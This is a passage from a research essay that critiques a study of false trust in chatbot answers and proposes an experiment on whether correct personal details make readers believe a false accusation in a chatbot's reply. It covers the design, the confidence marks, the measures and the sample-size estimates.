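Palod and colleagues write that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but in their figures false trust was highest when readers saw no explanation. A one-sided argument increased the share of wrong answers that readers accepted, from 54 to 58 percent, but false trust still fell because readers also accepted many more right answers.

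The group given arguments for and against the answer did best on both measures. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 7 percentage points from the answer-only group could easily be due to chance.

False trust also depends on how many answers are wrong in the first place. Readers who saw a one-sided argument accepted 58 percent of wrong answers and 74 percent of right ones. If only a tenth of the answers had been wrong, the same readers' false trust would have been

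> (0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.74) ≈ 0.08

instead of 0.44. A study should therefore also report what share of wrong claims readers accept.

For biographies, false trust needs to be split by centrality, as ECE does. Someone who believes all ten claims about Tolvay has a false trust of 10 percent overall, but 50 percent on the two central claims and 100 percent on the accusation.

### A proposed experiment on credibility spillover

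The experiment proposed below is meant to fill the gap in existing studies of belief. It adds true accusations and marks to the four-group outline above.

The researchers would invent people and write a file on each one, which settles what is true of that person. Participants would first learn a few facts from the file, such as a home town, school and profession, and pass a short memory test. They would then read a chatbot's reply about the person. Three things would vary:

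- the central claim, such as a conviction for fraud, is true or false according to a part of the file that participants never see
- the details around it are correct, wrong or absent
- the reply has marks or no marks

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions. Participants would rate only the probability that the central claim is true. The researchers could pay them according to the Brier score, so that they would earn the most on average by reporting their real belief.

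Credibility spillover is then a simple difference, measured first without marks:

> spillover = average belief in the false claim with correct details − average belief in it without details

If belief averaged 47 percent with correct details and 40 percent without any, spillover would be 7 points. If the corresponding figures with marks were 22 and 20 percent, spillover would fall to 2 points. Other comparisons would help to explain the result:

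| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| False claim with correct details, against wrong details | whether it matters that the details are correct |
| False claim with wrong details, against no details | whether errors make readers suspicious |
| Spillover without marks, against spillover with marks | whether marks reduce spillover |
| True claim without marks, against with marks | whether marks also reduce belief in true claims |

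The marks should sometimes be wrong, as real ones are. If ● appeared on 45 of 50 true accusations and 5 of 50 false ones, and ○ appeared on the rest, 90 percent of ● accusations and 10 percent of ○ accusations would be true. Participants could learn these rates from practice examples. If they then judged ● accusations 70 percent likely to be true on average and ○ accusations 40 percent likely, they would miss the actual rates by 20 and 30 points, an average gap of 25. The experiment would have to show unsourced accusations with a mark, although a real chatbot would do better to leave those accusations out.

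A reply with details is longer than a bare accusation, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can raise confidence. The version without details should therefore replace them with neutral text of the same length that is unrelated to the person, such as a description of how the chatbot works. A small extra group could read the bare accusation to check whether the neutral text itself affects belief.

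The same accusation, word for word, should be true of some invented people and false of others, so that the true and false versions are equally plausible. The small and large fabrications about Napoleon's height were not. A separate group of participants should check beforehand that the personal details don't make the accusation seem more likely. A chemistry degree wouldn't do this for a fraud conviction, but it could for a conviction for manufacturing drugs.

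The accusation should appear first for some participants and last for others. In the half-truth experiments, posts that began with a true statement sometimes got higher ratings, so a test that always put the accusation last might overestimate spillover.

The researchers would also need to tell some participants that the details and the accusation were chosen independently. These participants would have no good reason to believe the accusation more when the details were correct. Participants who weren't told this might reasonably infer that a source that gets someone's home town right is well informed, so it would not necessarily be a mistake for them to believe the accusation more. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the effect comes from that inference.

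Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting a spillover of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per version, or roughly 4,700 for all 12. Detecting that marks remove an effect of this size takes about 780 people in each of the four versions involved, and detecting that they halve it takes about 3,100 in each. Fewer participants would be needed if each judged several people. However, photographs affected belief only when participants saw claims both with and without them, so some participants should judge just one person, as someone who looks up Tolvay would.
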